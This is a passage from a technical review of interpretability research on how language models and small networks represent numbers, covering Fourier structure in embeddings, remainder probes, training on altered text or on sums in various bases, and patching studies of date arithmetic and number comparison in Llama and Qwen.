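κ = 100 · (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T),

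which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. For last digits, a kappa of 85.4 means that the probe got 86.9% right.

The experiment compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, which read text by updating a running summary: the recent Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and the much older LSTM. The table gives kappa for last digits under two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, which turn gradients into weight updates.

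| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not tested | about 0 |

The spectra of all four networks had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the transformer, but in the direction that best separates last digits, the LSTM's ratio of variation between digits to variation within them was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, which suggests that it had learned little beyond how common each number is. In their FoNE paper, Zhou and colleagues describe the same weakness in language models generally, whose number embeddings mainly reflect how often the numbers appear in text.

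Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Residual connections, which let each layer add to its input instead of replacing it, as in a transformer, raised kappa from about 0 to 39 for last digits and to 85 for telling odd from even.

This is a problem for a simple version of the statistics account, because every network was trained on the same text. The text explains the spikes, but it does not determine whether the remainders become separable. Embedding size does not explain the differences either, since all the networks had 1,024-dimensional embeddings. The LSTM had fewer parameters outside its embeddings than the transformer (101 million compared with 189 million), but the improvement from residual connections makes it less likely that this was the main reason for its failure.

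The learning account fits better, because residual connections give the training signal a more direct path to the embeddings. The optimiser's effect also fits this account, though it was indirect. In the Muon runs, Muon updated only the weight matrices inside the layers, while AdamW still updated the embeddings, so the embeddings differed because the layers that used them had learned differently. The learning rate for those layers was also ten times higher with Muon, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the learning rate. Neither training setup was better for every network.

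### Changing the numbers in the text

To find out which parts of the text matter, Fu and colleagues kept the transformer and the Muon recipe fixed and removed different kinds of information:

- They replaced every number with a random draw, which kept only how common each number was.
- They replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents. This kept the usual order of numbers but broke their connection with the surrounding words.
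- They cut the text into short windows, so that the model had less context.
- They left the text alone but restricted attention, so that only one, two or eight numbers could interact.

| Training condition | Kappa for last digits |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| Up to eight numbers interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Up to two numbers interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
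| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No numbers interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers drawn at random | about 0 |

The spikes were nearly identical in every condition. Even the model trained on randomly drawn numbers had them, so they require only that some numbers are more common than others. This explanation is simpler than the statistical one for months, which relies on co-occurrence. A spike in a model's embeddings is therefore no evidence that the model uses waves to calculate. The evidence for the number helix in GPT-J is stronger because it comes from replacing parts of the model's state.

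Separable remainders needed more than frequencies, but they did not need arithmetic. When no two numbers could interact, the model never had a sum in its context and could not compare two numbers or continue a count. The probe still got about half of the last digits right and told odd from even about 93% of the time. Associations between numbers and words must have been enough for this. For instance, "about" probably comes before 50 more often than before 47. Windows of two tokens gave a similar result, and they also rule out addition because even "3 + 4" does not fit.

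These two conditions are the best evidence here for the statistics account. They also show that a transformer learns more from such associations than older methods do. On the same text, word2vec scored 29.3, and a method that uses a co-occurrence table directly scored 27.1.

The improvement from 45.0 to 85.4 is harder to interpret. When numbers can interact, the model can learn from lists, ranges and page numbers, but also from worked sums, which educational text is likely to contain. The computation account could therefore explain part of the gain. Adding up the losses in the table would not give each source's share, because the conditions overlap. For example, short windows also keep numbers apart.

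During training on the original text, the power at periods 2, 5 and 10 rose smoothly together with the probe scores. This gives little support to the idea that the spikes at these periods come first, even though they require only the simplest statistics. There was no sudden change like the one in networks that grok modular addition.

### Remainders that the last digit does not reveal

In the transformer trained on the original text, linear probes for remainders scored 96.1 for division by 2, 63.5 for 5 and 34.9 for 4, but close to 0 for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is lower than the 85.4 for last digits, even though the last digit determines that remainder. The information is present but harder for a linear probe to read as a remainder, because the probe has to group numbers ending in 2 with those ending in 7, and 3 with 8, while the difference between odd and even separates them.

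Larger models trained on more text can represent other remainders.

| Model | Parameters | Division by 3 | By 7 | By 9 | By 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3 billion | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

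Decimal notation doesn't directly show a number's remainder when divided by 3, 7 or 9, so something else must produce these remainders in the models. Bigger models may learn them because they do more mathematics, or from text about dozens, weeks and multiplication tables. Nobody has yet run the altered-text experiments on models this large, so either explanation is possible.

The researchers also tested numbers up to 999,999, which span two or three tokens, by probing the model's state at the last token. Kappa was at least 88 for remainders after division by 1,000 and about 0 for division by 7. This test is weaker than the one on embeddings, because if the model receives 123456 as the tokens 123 and 456, the last token alone gives the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 100 or 1,000. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, found that a probe recovers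 remainders of this kind as accurately from an untrained, randomly initialized network as from a trained one. The embedding tests avoid this problem, because a probe trained on random embeddings could not do better than chance on numbers it had not seen.

### Training on sums alone

The experiments without text are the most favorable test of the computation account. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights to add. In one version, numbers had up to nine digits and could span several tokens. In the other, no sum exceeded 999, so every number was a single token.

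With multi-token numbers, the embeddings developed sharp spikes, and kappa was nearly perfect for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 under both optimisers. A probe that projected the embeddings onto a circle got 84% of last digits right, compared with 11% for single-token numbers. The networks trained on single-token numbers had no consistent spikes, and their remainders were not separable. There were only about 500,000 different sums, and each appeared roughly 1,000 times in training. After about 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, one training run with AdamW suddenly began to get unseen sums right, while another never did.

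The tokenizer matters because it turns ordinary addition into addition on a cycle. Take 257,648 + 131,795 = 389,443, with each number split into two blocks of three digits. The last blocks add up to 648 + 795 = 1,443, but the last output token has to be 443, with 1 carried to the next block. For each pair of blocks a and b, the network must output

(a + b + carry) mod 1000.

With single tokens, no sum goes past 999. Every sum is therefore the same on a cycle of 1,000, a cycle of 1,111 or an ordinary number line, so the task does not favour any particular cycle. These models also use the same matrix to read in tokens and to score possible outputs, so training them to pick the right output block directly affects the embeddings.

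In a closer comparison, the researchers changed only the tokenizer and kept the task as six-digit sums. Splitting numbers into blocks of three digits produced the spikes and separable remainders, while storing most numbers as single tokens produced neither. But single tokens for six-digit numbers require a vocabulary of up to a million numbers, so each token appears much less often in training, which could also have prevented the network from learning.

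These results fit the computation account if it is corrected to require adding on a cycle, because learning to add is not enough to produce circles. Zhou and colleagues had already found that GPT-2-XL learned to add without forming circles when they trained it on sums from random weights. Text statistics cannot explain the result, because the experiment uses no text, and pairwise statistics of the sums are as uninformative here as in modular addition. But the learning account also predicts waves here, since the same cyclic shifts shape the gradients. The experiment therefore distinguishes the statistics account from the other two, but does not help choose between the computation and learning accounts.

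It also does not explain why periods 2, 5 and 10 are favoured. A circle on which the numbers 0 to 999 make 137 turns works for addition on a cycle of 1,000, but it does not separate numbers by their last digit. The numbers ending in 3, for example, are spread evenly around it. Fu and colleagues argue that power at period 1,000 and its overtones implies power at every period that divides 1,000. This does not follow, because by their definition that power is the total variation among the 1,000 embeddings, and all of it could lie in waves like the one with 137 turns.

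### Bases 10, 15 and 16

One possibility is the way numbers are written. The researchers trained networks on sums of up to six digits in three bases.

| Base | Prime factors | Separable remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 × 5 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | none |

Base 15 is the most informative case because the 300-million-parameter language model could not represent division by 3. Without text, the preferred periods depended on the base in which the network had to add.

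Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese remainder theorem. In base 10, the remainders after division by 2 and by 5 together determine a digit. For example, an odd digit that leaves 2 after division by 5 must be 7. A network can therefore add last digits by doing two smaller, independent additions, one for each remainder. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 is not the product of two smaller numbers without a common factor, so addition in base 16 can't be split into independent parts.

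Carrying is unlikely to explain why base 16 was different. An incoming carry changes the outgoing carry only if the two digits being added sum to one less than the base. This happens for 1 in 15 pairs of random digits in base 15 and 1 in 16 pairs in base 16, which is almost the same rate.

The coprime-factor explanation also has a problem. Addition in blocks of three decimal digits takes place on a cycle of 1,000, whose coprime factors, 8 and 125, cannot be split further. If a power of two does not lead a network to separate odd from even in base 16, the factor 8 should not do so in base 10 either, yet the probes for odd and even were nearly perfect there. In both bases, whether a sum is odd depends only on which of its inputs are odd. Both therefore contain this smaller problem, but base 16 has no second, independent problem to combine it with.

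Evidence from modular addition is mixed. McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to use the Chinese remainder theorem whenever the modulus had suitable factors. On addition modulo 66, networks of every architecture they tested were more likely to learn frequencies that share a factor with 66. But networks often learned only one such frequency, along with several that shared no factor. In one network trained modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, the main frequencies were 8, 25, 35 and 42. Frequencies 35 and 42 sort numbers exactly by their remainder after division by 13, but none of the four sorts them exactly by their remainder after division by 7. The network therefore lacked one of the two parts the theorem requires, and used the approximate method described earlier instead.

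The logarithmic growth in the number of frequencies, described earlier, also held for powers of two such as 64 and 256, so networks can evidently use waves to add on cycles of these lengths. The base-16 network, whose spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies, may have placed its numbers on circles that remainder probes cannot detect. It also matters whether that network learned to add at all, which Fu and colleagues do not make clear.

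Other work suggests that the preference for factors depends on the network and the task. The two-layer networks in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* had no preferred frequencies. However, *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that transformers trained on multiplication reuse the frequencies of smaller cycles when they represent larger combined ones, which is closer to what the coprime-factor explanation predicts. Training addition networks in bases 9 and 25 would test this explanation directly. Neither base has coprime factors, so if it is right, the networks should fail in both, as they do in base 16.

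### When the task needs a remainder the base hides

The task, as well as the number system, influences which remainders a network learns. In *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023), transformers had to find the largest number that divides both of two inputs. Their correct answers were all products of divisors of the base. With base 210, they learned to recognise divisibility by 4 but not by 8, because the last two digits determine only the former. Models using base 2 could learn powers of two from the zeros at the end of a number, so a network can learn a remainder that helps with its task even when the base has no coprime factors.

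A task can lead networks to learn remainders even when the notation makes them hard to read. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (2025) studies the Collatz sequence, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number n with 3n + 1. The calculation depends on remainders after division by powers of two, and models learned to sort numbers by these remainders even when the numbers were written in odd bases. Yet when the researchers trained models only to convert numbers between bases, just 8 of 108 reached 98% accuracy, all in cases where one base is a power or multiple of the other. The evidence for the sorting is which inputs the models get right, so it does not reveal the shape of the models' internal number representations.

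Gomezjurado Gonzalez separated the effect of the base from that of the operation more cleanly, using a single Collatz step. When a network triples a number in base 6, the carry from each digit depends only on that digit, while in base 8 it can also depend on the carry from the previous digit. The network needed about 410 training numbers to reach 90% accuracy in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8. Replacing 3n + 1 with 5n + 1 moved the advantage from base 6 to bases divisible by 5. Before training, Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted which bases would be easier. The results support the idea that how well a notation works depends on the calculation, but the experiment measured how much data a network needs, not the shape of its representations.

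### Useful without having been selected

Fu and colleagues further trained two of their language models on six- and nine-digit addition. The model originally trained on the unaltered text improved markedly faster than the one trained on randomly drawn numbers. Both had Fourier spikes, but only the faster model had separable remainders.

A shape can be useful for a task without having been selected for it. The runs in which no numbers could interact show that much of the structure arises from associations between numbers and words. A network that later has to add can then use that structure. Someone who looked only at the finished network would find that it places numbers on circles and uses them to add, and might wrongly conclude that addition had produced the circles.

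The comparison doesn't prove that the remainders caused the faster learning. Drawing numbers at random also removes all other information the text contains about them, such as which numbers are large and which tend to follow one another. The GPT-2 experiment by Zhou and colleagues had the same weakness. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers and Why You Should Care* comes closer to isolating the effect of the waves. It reports that different families of language models have equivalent wave structures, and that strengthening these structures in a model can reduce its arithmetic errors.

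To better test whether the waves can help with addition without having been selected for it, researchers could start from the model in which no numbers could interact. They could copy its number embeddings into two new networks, remove the waves at periods 2, 5 and 10 from one copy, and train both networks to add. The original model never had two numbers to add, so selection for addition could not have produced those waves. Any advantage of the network with intact embeddings would have to come from a shape inherited from text.

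## Whether models calculate with the shapes they contain

Language models place the months on a circle, where one fixed matrix could compute "six months after August" as a half turn, but they don't necessarily calculate this way. Researchers have traced this calculation closely in Llama 3.1-8B and found that the model uses a different method.

### What the weekday circle carries

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months without searching for either. They took feature dictionaries for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, grouped features that point in similar directions, and scored each group on how hard it was to split into independent one-dimensional parts. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, weekdays ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th.

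They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also represents weekdays and months as circles, but it answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as guessing would give, so a model can have these circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

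To test whether the two better models use the circle, the researchers changed the state at the token for the day or month. They fitted a circle within the five strongest principal components, moved the state to the point for a different day or month, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state. It usually worked better than copying all five components from another prompt, but that comparison favours the circle because copying left the rest of the state in place, along with any information it held about the original day or month.

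The circle from the feature dictionary worked too. At layer 8 of Mistral, it put the target answer 2.01 points ahead of the original one on average, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the weekday prompts. When the researchers used the same two circles at layer 6, the dictionary circle gave a lead of 2.32, while the fitted circle had no effect. They also placed Mistral's state at many angles and distances from the centre, and concluded that the model reads the day from the angle.

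These experiments show that later layers can get the day from the circle, but not how they use it. Moving the point would change the answer if the model calculates by rotating around the circle, because the rotation would start from a different place. It would also change the answer if the model uses the point only to identify "August", then looks up the number 8 and adds 6.

### Fourteen, then February

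Feucht and colleagues distinguished between these two possibilities in Llama 3.1-8B. They tested it on months, weekdays and times on a 24-hour clock, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and on ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

They first looked for where the model combines its inputs, using a method called distributed alignment search. The method trains a matrix R, whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length one, to pick out the part of the model's state that holds one quantity. It takes the state h from one prompt and overwrites only that part with its value from a second prompt, whose state is g:

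h → h + R(Rᵀg − Rᵀh).

Suppose the first prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. If R has isolated the starting month, the patched model should answer December, two months after October. The researchers trained R on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested it on 512 others. They did this separately for each task, layer and quantity, always at the last token of the prompt.

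All four tasks pointed to the MLP at layer 18. The table shows how often the patch produced the predicted answer.

| Task | Starting item, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

The score for the starting month fell by about 80 points after this MLP, so the model had mostly combined the two inputs by then. In ordinary addition, the two inputs were already harder to separate before the MLP.

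If the model had rotated a circle of months, that circle should appear at the last token around layer 18, but linear probes could not reliably detect it there until layers 22 to 25. The probes covered only the five strongest principal components and could have missed a weaker circle, so their results are less decisive than the patching experiments.

The researchers first copied the answer part of the state from sums into date questions. If the model stores the intermediate result as 14, copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make it answer February. At the best layers, copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in all three date tasks. In the months task, it did so about as often as the model answers correctly without intervention.

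They then patched in the other direction, copying the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and the model answered 14. Patches from month questions gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. Sums in date questions never reach 100, so the model may not specify the hundreds digit there. The patch never made the model answer with a month.

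The numbers also distinguished 3 from 15, although both correspond to March. A circle of period 12 could not have carried this information, because it puts both numbers on the same point. On month questions that the model got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", patching still revealed the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

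### The neurons that do the adding

The model does add on circles, but they are the ones it uses for ordinary numbers. On the circle with period 10, August, as the number 8, is at 288° and six is at 216°. These add up to 504°, which is equivalent to 144°, the angle for 4. Circles with other periods narrow the answer down to 14, as in the earlier example of 27 + 38.

To test whether these circles matter, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums alone to find them, then used the probes to change the answers to date questions. This required enlarging the circles to ten times their normal size. On average, the probability moved to the intended answer, but the method was less reliable on single prompts. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" and largely failed on "three months after January". States with circles this large are far from anything the model normally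 produces, so this is weaker evidence than the patches between tasks.

The 28 neurons at layer 18 give better evidence that the tasks share a mechanism. The researchers chose them because their outputs lie largely in the part of the state that holds the answer to a sum. When they chose neurons separately for months, weekdays and hours, each set contained only neurons from the 28, except for one extra neuron in the hours set. The table shows accuracy for offsets within one cycle.

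| Task | Unchanged | The 28 set to zero | All others in the MLP set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 14.6% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 20.4% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 16.3% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 3.0% |

Two of the 28 distinguish odd from even sums. Without those two, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers, which is the kind of error a circle of period 2 should prevent.

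These neurons partly fill a gap in the account of GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication in the clock algorithm. For questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply two values read from the residual stream, one that depends mainly on the starting time and one that depends mainly on the offset. In one neuron, the first value responds to starting times that are multiples of five, such as 15:00, and the second to offsets that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by five, such as six or eleven hours. The outputs of all the neurons for one period add up to a vector at roughly the angle of the sum.

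In ordinary addition, each of the 28 uses both numbers in both readings, so their roles are less clearly separated. The final angles are right in either case, but the product of coordinates that defines the clock algorithm is easiest to recognise in the date tasks.

### What remains of the month circle

The experiments rule out only that Llama 3.1-8B adds months by turning a circle of period 12. They don't conflict with the results of Engels and colleagues, who moved the circle at the token for the month, before the addition takes place. The model can read "August" from that circle and then treat it as the number 8.

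That reading requires more than a linear map, because a linear map of a plain ring of months produces only waves that complete one turn a year. The wave that separates odd months from even ones completes six turns a year, and a wave of period 10 does not complete a whole number of turns. So the model must either use other information about each month or convert the ring with nonlinear steps, much like looking up twelve entries in a table. It also has to convert 14 back to February, and Feucht and colleagues did not trace how it does this.

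This method would be roundabout for a network that only had to add months, but a language model has to add ordinary numbers anyway, and using the same neurons for dates means it doesn't have to learn a second mechanism. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would fit a version of the computation account in which the resources used by the whole network matter. Word co-occurrence is enough to explain the month circle itself.

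Llama 3.1-8B's errors seem to support the idea that it converts months to ordinary numbers to add them. Rotating around a circle would be no harder from November than from January, but the model answered every month question correctly when the sum was at most 12, 68% when it was from 13 to 24, and 31% when it was from 25 to 36. In the earlier test, however, Llama 3 8B got at most one of the 78 questions that pass December wrong. That test used a different version of Llama and a different prompt, and it compared only the scores of the twelve months. Whether passing December makes a question harder may therefore depend on how the question is asked.

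Weekdays fit the account less neatly because they have no standard numbering. When the researchers patched from weekday questions into sums, the results were four higher than they would be with Monday as 1, as if Monday were 5. But using the circles to change answers worked best with Saturday as 0. These two numberings may be compatible. The weekday circles repeat every ten numbers, so 0 to 6 have the same positions on them as 10 to 16, and if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10 and the following Friday is 16.

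The evidence also covers only questions that add an offset. Mistral 7B might use a different mechanism, possibly rotating its circular representation of the months, to answer questions such as "Which month is four months before July?" or "How many months from July to September?"

### Which of two numbers is larger

Circles, unlike lines, are poor for telling which of two numbers is larger. On a circle of period 10, the difference between two angles is the same whether the first number is 3 larger or 7 smaller. A circle of period 100 has the same problem when two-digit numbers are more than 50 apart.

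Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied number comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Each prompt gave one worked example, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". The model got every pair of different two-digit numbers right.

At layer 13, the numbers lie on a curve. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find a single direction at the first number's position that controls the comparison. They took a prompt with 12 and 61, and replaced only the coordinate along this direction with its value from a prompt with 99 and 61. The model then answered 12. It had apparently treated the first number as the larger one and copied the number at that position. This replacement produced the same kind of answer in 94% of new examples.

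This is a hard test of whether the curve matters, because the patch left every other coordinate at its value for 12 and so moved the state off the curve. The model's output mostly followed the one coordinate that had changed.

A search like this can also find a direction that works by accident. A direction found with only 16 examples worked in all of them but in 69% of new ones, so the researchers used 128. For two-digit numbers, a second search from a different starting point found almost the same direction. For three-digit numbers, the two searches agreed less closely, and their directions worked in 86% and 80% of new examples.

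The rest of the calculation has four steps:

- At layer 14, one attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. It writes the copy along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for the second number.
- Adding the two gives a point in a plane, v₁·f₁(y₁) + v₂·f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are the two directions, and f₁ and f₂ generally rise with the number.
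- Neurons in the MLP at layer 14 respond to limited regions of this plane. Some compare the numbers only within a certain range, while others detect the range.
- Neurons at layer 15 combine these local results. They are positive whenever the second number is larger and negative otherwise, and they write the outcome along a single direction.

The model compares locally first, even though a straight boundary already separates the two cases in the plane. This may be because a linear reading gives an amount, which is small when the numbers are close. Choosing an answer requires a clear yes or no, and turning the amount into that takes a nonlinear step.

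Patching the two directions separately worked nearly as well as patching the whole plane, which supports the idea that the model simply adds them. Moving the state around the plane also changed the answer as predicted. Of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs, the researchers identified 12 that mattered for both numbers, six in each MLP. Holding those 12 at their old values greatly weakened the effect of patching the plane.

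With three numbers, the model builds the same kind of sum with a third direction. At the second and third numbers, it stores whether each is the largest so far, and a later attention head attends back to the largest. The evidence is weaker here because patches usually shifted the scores without changing the answer.

The main limitation is that the two-digit patching experiments only used pairs of numbers at least ten apart, which a rough estimate of size is enough to compare. In the plane, the first number explains 87% of the variation in its own coordinate. If that coordinate rose evenly with the number, the remaining scatter would correspond to an error of about ten, too much to compare 56 with 57 reliably. Some of the scatter may depend on the second number, in which case later neurons could correct for it. The model does compare close pairs correctly, but these experiments don't show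 whether it uses other parts of the curve to do so.

Hindupur and colleagues also point out that their patches show which directions are sufficient to change the answer. Removing those directions might not stop the model from comparing numbers, because it may have other ways to do so.

### Following the curve

Other experiments seem to show that a model's behaviour does depend on the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1-8B on questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. At layer 28 of 32, they averaged the model's states for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities for the same answers.

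They then moved the state from one answer to another in 50 steps, for example from Tuesday to Friday. When the state followed the curve, the most likely answer changed to Wednesday, then Thursday, then Friday. A straight path made probability jump between answers that are not neighbours, and sometimes shifted it to unrelated words.

To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers compared them with the nearest point on the output curve. For two sets of probabilities p and q, the distance is

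−log Σ √(pᵢ·qᵢ), summed over all answers i,

which is zero when they are identical. They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for internal states that would produce it, then measured how well those states matched the curve of internal states. In each cell below, the first figure is for the curve or the reverse search and the second is for a straight line.

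| Task | Total distance from natural outputs | Correlation of internal distance with output distance | Match to the internal curve (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.999 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.999 / 0.36 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

The curve did better on every measure, and also when the model had to learn a new arrangement from its prompt. For that test, the researchers assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid and listed them in the order of a random walk. Moving the state along one dimension of the fitted surface changed the predicted column and left the row almost unchanged.

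Following the curve moves a model more smoothly from one answer to another than following a straight line does. This is weaker evidence about how the model calculates, because by layer 28 the model has already done the addition and its state mainly represents the answer. The fitted curve passes through the average states for Wednesday and Thursday by construction, so moving along it from Tuesday to Friday should produce those answers. A straight line from Tuesday to Friday misses those states.

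A fairer comparison would be with moving in short straight steps from each day to the next. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of each step would be 90% of the radius from the center, or 97% for twelve months. If these steps worked as well as following the curve, the order of the answers would matter but not the smooth shape between them.

The same study includes a small network trained to predict video frames of a car climbing a hill. Moving the network's internal state along a straight line gave blurred images of the car, while following the curved path showed the car moving smoothly. The accompanying probabilities are a less independent check, because the researchers calculated them from the distances between the network's internal state and the average states for each position.

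### Seven days with little between them

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the weekday experiment with the same questions at an earlier point in Llama 3.1-8B. They moved the state at the weekday token at layer 2, so most of the model's layers could still process the change. The outputs now changed in steps, staying nearly constant close to each day and changing quickly in between.

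In sentences without arithmetic, a small move along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between two days as at a day. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL. The ratios for sensitivity in all directions together were much closer to 1, at 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01 for the three models in the same order.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps between days on the ring. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the state slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring might represent continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts, but they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than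 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours.

The gaps between weekdays on the ring also stayed empty when the model was uncertain about the day. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", its state moved towards the centre of the ring as the two days became equally likely. In ordinary web text, the weekdays formed seven clusters once the researchers subtracted the shift that the preceding words caused in all seven.

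The model could still be adding days by rotating the ring. Adding two days would be a rotation by two sevenths of a circle, which takes each day exactly to another, so the model would never need the points in between. But the results weaken the idea that a smooth curve drawn through seven averages must represent a smooth quantity. They may not carry over to ages or character counts, which have many more possible values than weekdays.

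### One shape, several operations

Addition needs exact remainders, which circles provide, but a line is enough for a rough comparison of size. The results in Llama and Qwen fit the idea that the operation determines which part of a shape matters. So do the earlier patches in GPT-J, where including the line with the circles made only a small difference to addition.

But the type of operation alone doesn't predict what part a shape plays in the calculation. Claude 3.5 Haiku also compares two quantities when it decides whether to break a line, and it does this by rotating one curve against another. It has to detect a gap of a few characters between counts as high as 150, which takes more precision than comparing 99 with 61. Later in the same task, when Haiku checks whether the next word fits, a flat boundary is enough, much as in Qwen.

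These results come from different models, which may store numbers differently. A direct test would change a number's position on the line and on the circles separately in one model. Moving 27 to 57 on the line alone should change which of 27 and 40 the model picks as larger, but not the last digit of its answer to 27 + 38. Moving it from 7 to 4 on the period-10 circle alone should change that digit, but not the comparison.

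*The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared several tasks within single models, but without changing any internal states. The numbers 1 to 9 were placed in sentences about quantity, order, arithmetic, and odd or prime numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. But the numbers kept a similar arrangement across tasks, so a linear map could align most pairs of tasks well.

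In the sentences about odd and even numbers, the direction separating the two groups was at 88.8° to the direction for size. For prime and composite numbers, the angle was 68.8°. The choice of numbers may explain much of this difference. From 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, but the primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so those two groups also differ in average size. The small overlap between tasks is consistent with each operation using its own part of the representation. But Hu and colleagues measured the overlap on individual sentences, and the sentences for different tasks also used different words, which may have reduced it.

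## Predicting a shape from the operations it must serve

Most of the evidence for the computation account explains shapes that researchers had already seen. After finding a circle in a network, they can usually think of an operation that a circle makes easy. The account would be much stronger if researchers could use it to predict the shape before looking inside the network.

A prediction counts as a forecast here only if researchers specify in advance the operations that will act on the representation, the architecture that performs them, the objective that training is supposed to minimize, and the Gram matrix that follows. At least one rival account must also predict something different. The predictions about XOR and about the order in which networks learn features came from the learning account, and those about chords from text statistics. Predicting which quantity a network will represent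 is not enough either, because it doesn't specify how the values will be arranged.

### Deriving a shape for the running maximum

The best attempt so far is a small network that Hindupur and colleagues trained on sequences of 100 random numbers between 1 and 1,000. After each number, the network must output the largest it has received. Every number i has a trained embedding E(i) with 128 entries and a trained output vector U(i). A single attention head compares embeddings without the usual learned matrices, so an earlier number k gets the score E(q)·E(k)/√128 when the current number is q. The network outputs the number j whose U(j) has the largest inner product with the head's weighted average of the embeddings.

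Suppose that attention puts all its weight on the highest score, and that the sequence is 700, 300. The current number, 300, has to attend to 700, but it could also attend to itself. The network is therefore right only if

E(300)·E(700) > E(300)·E(300) = ‖E(300)‖².

An inner product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so E(700) must be longer than E(300). The same argument applies to every pair, so the vectors must get longer as the numbers get larger. This is true of any network that solves the task in this way, because the argument so far doesn't assume that the network is efficient.

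The cost matters for the direction of the vectors. Suppose each number's score for the next number must exceed its score for itself by a factor κ greater than 1:

E(i)·E(i+1) ≥ κ·‖E(i)‖².

Then E(i+1) is at least κ times as long as E(i), and exactly κ times as long only if both vectors point the same way. For a given first vector, the arrangement with the smallest total squared length therefore puts every vector on a ray from the origin, E(i) = a(i)·p, where p is a fixed direction and a(i) rises with i. With a constant factor, even 1% growth per step would make the last vector about 20,000 times as long as the first. But Hindupur and colleagues show that giving the maximum a set share of attention requires a minimum gap in the scores, not a constant ratio, so the factor can shrink as the vectors get longer.

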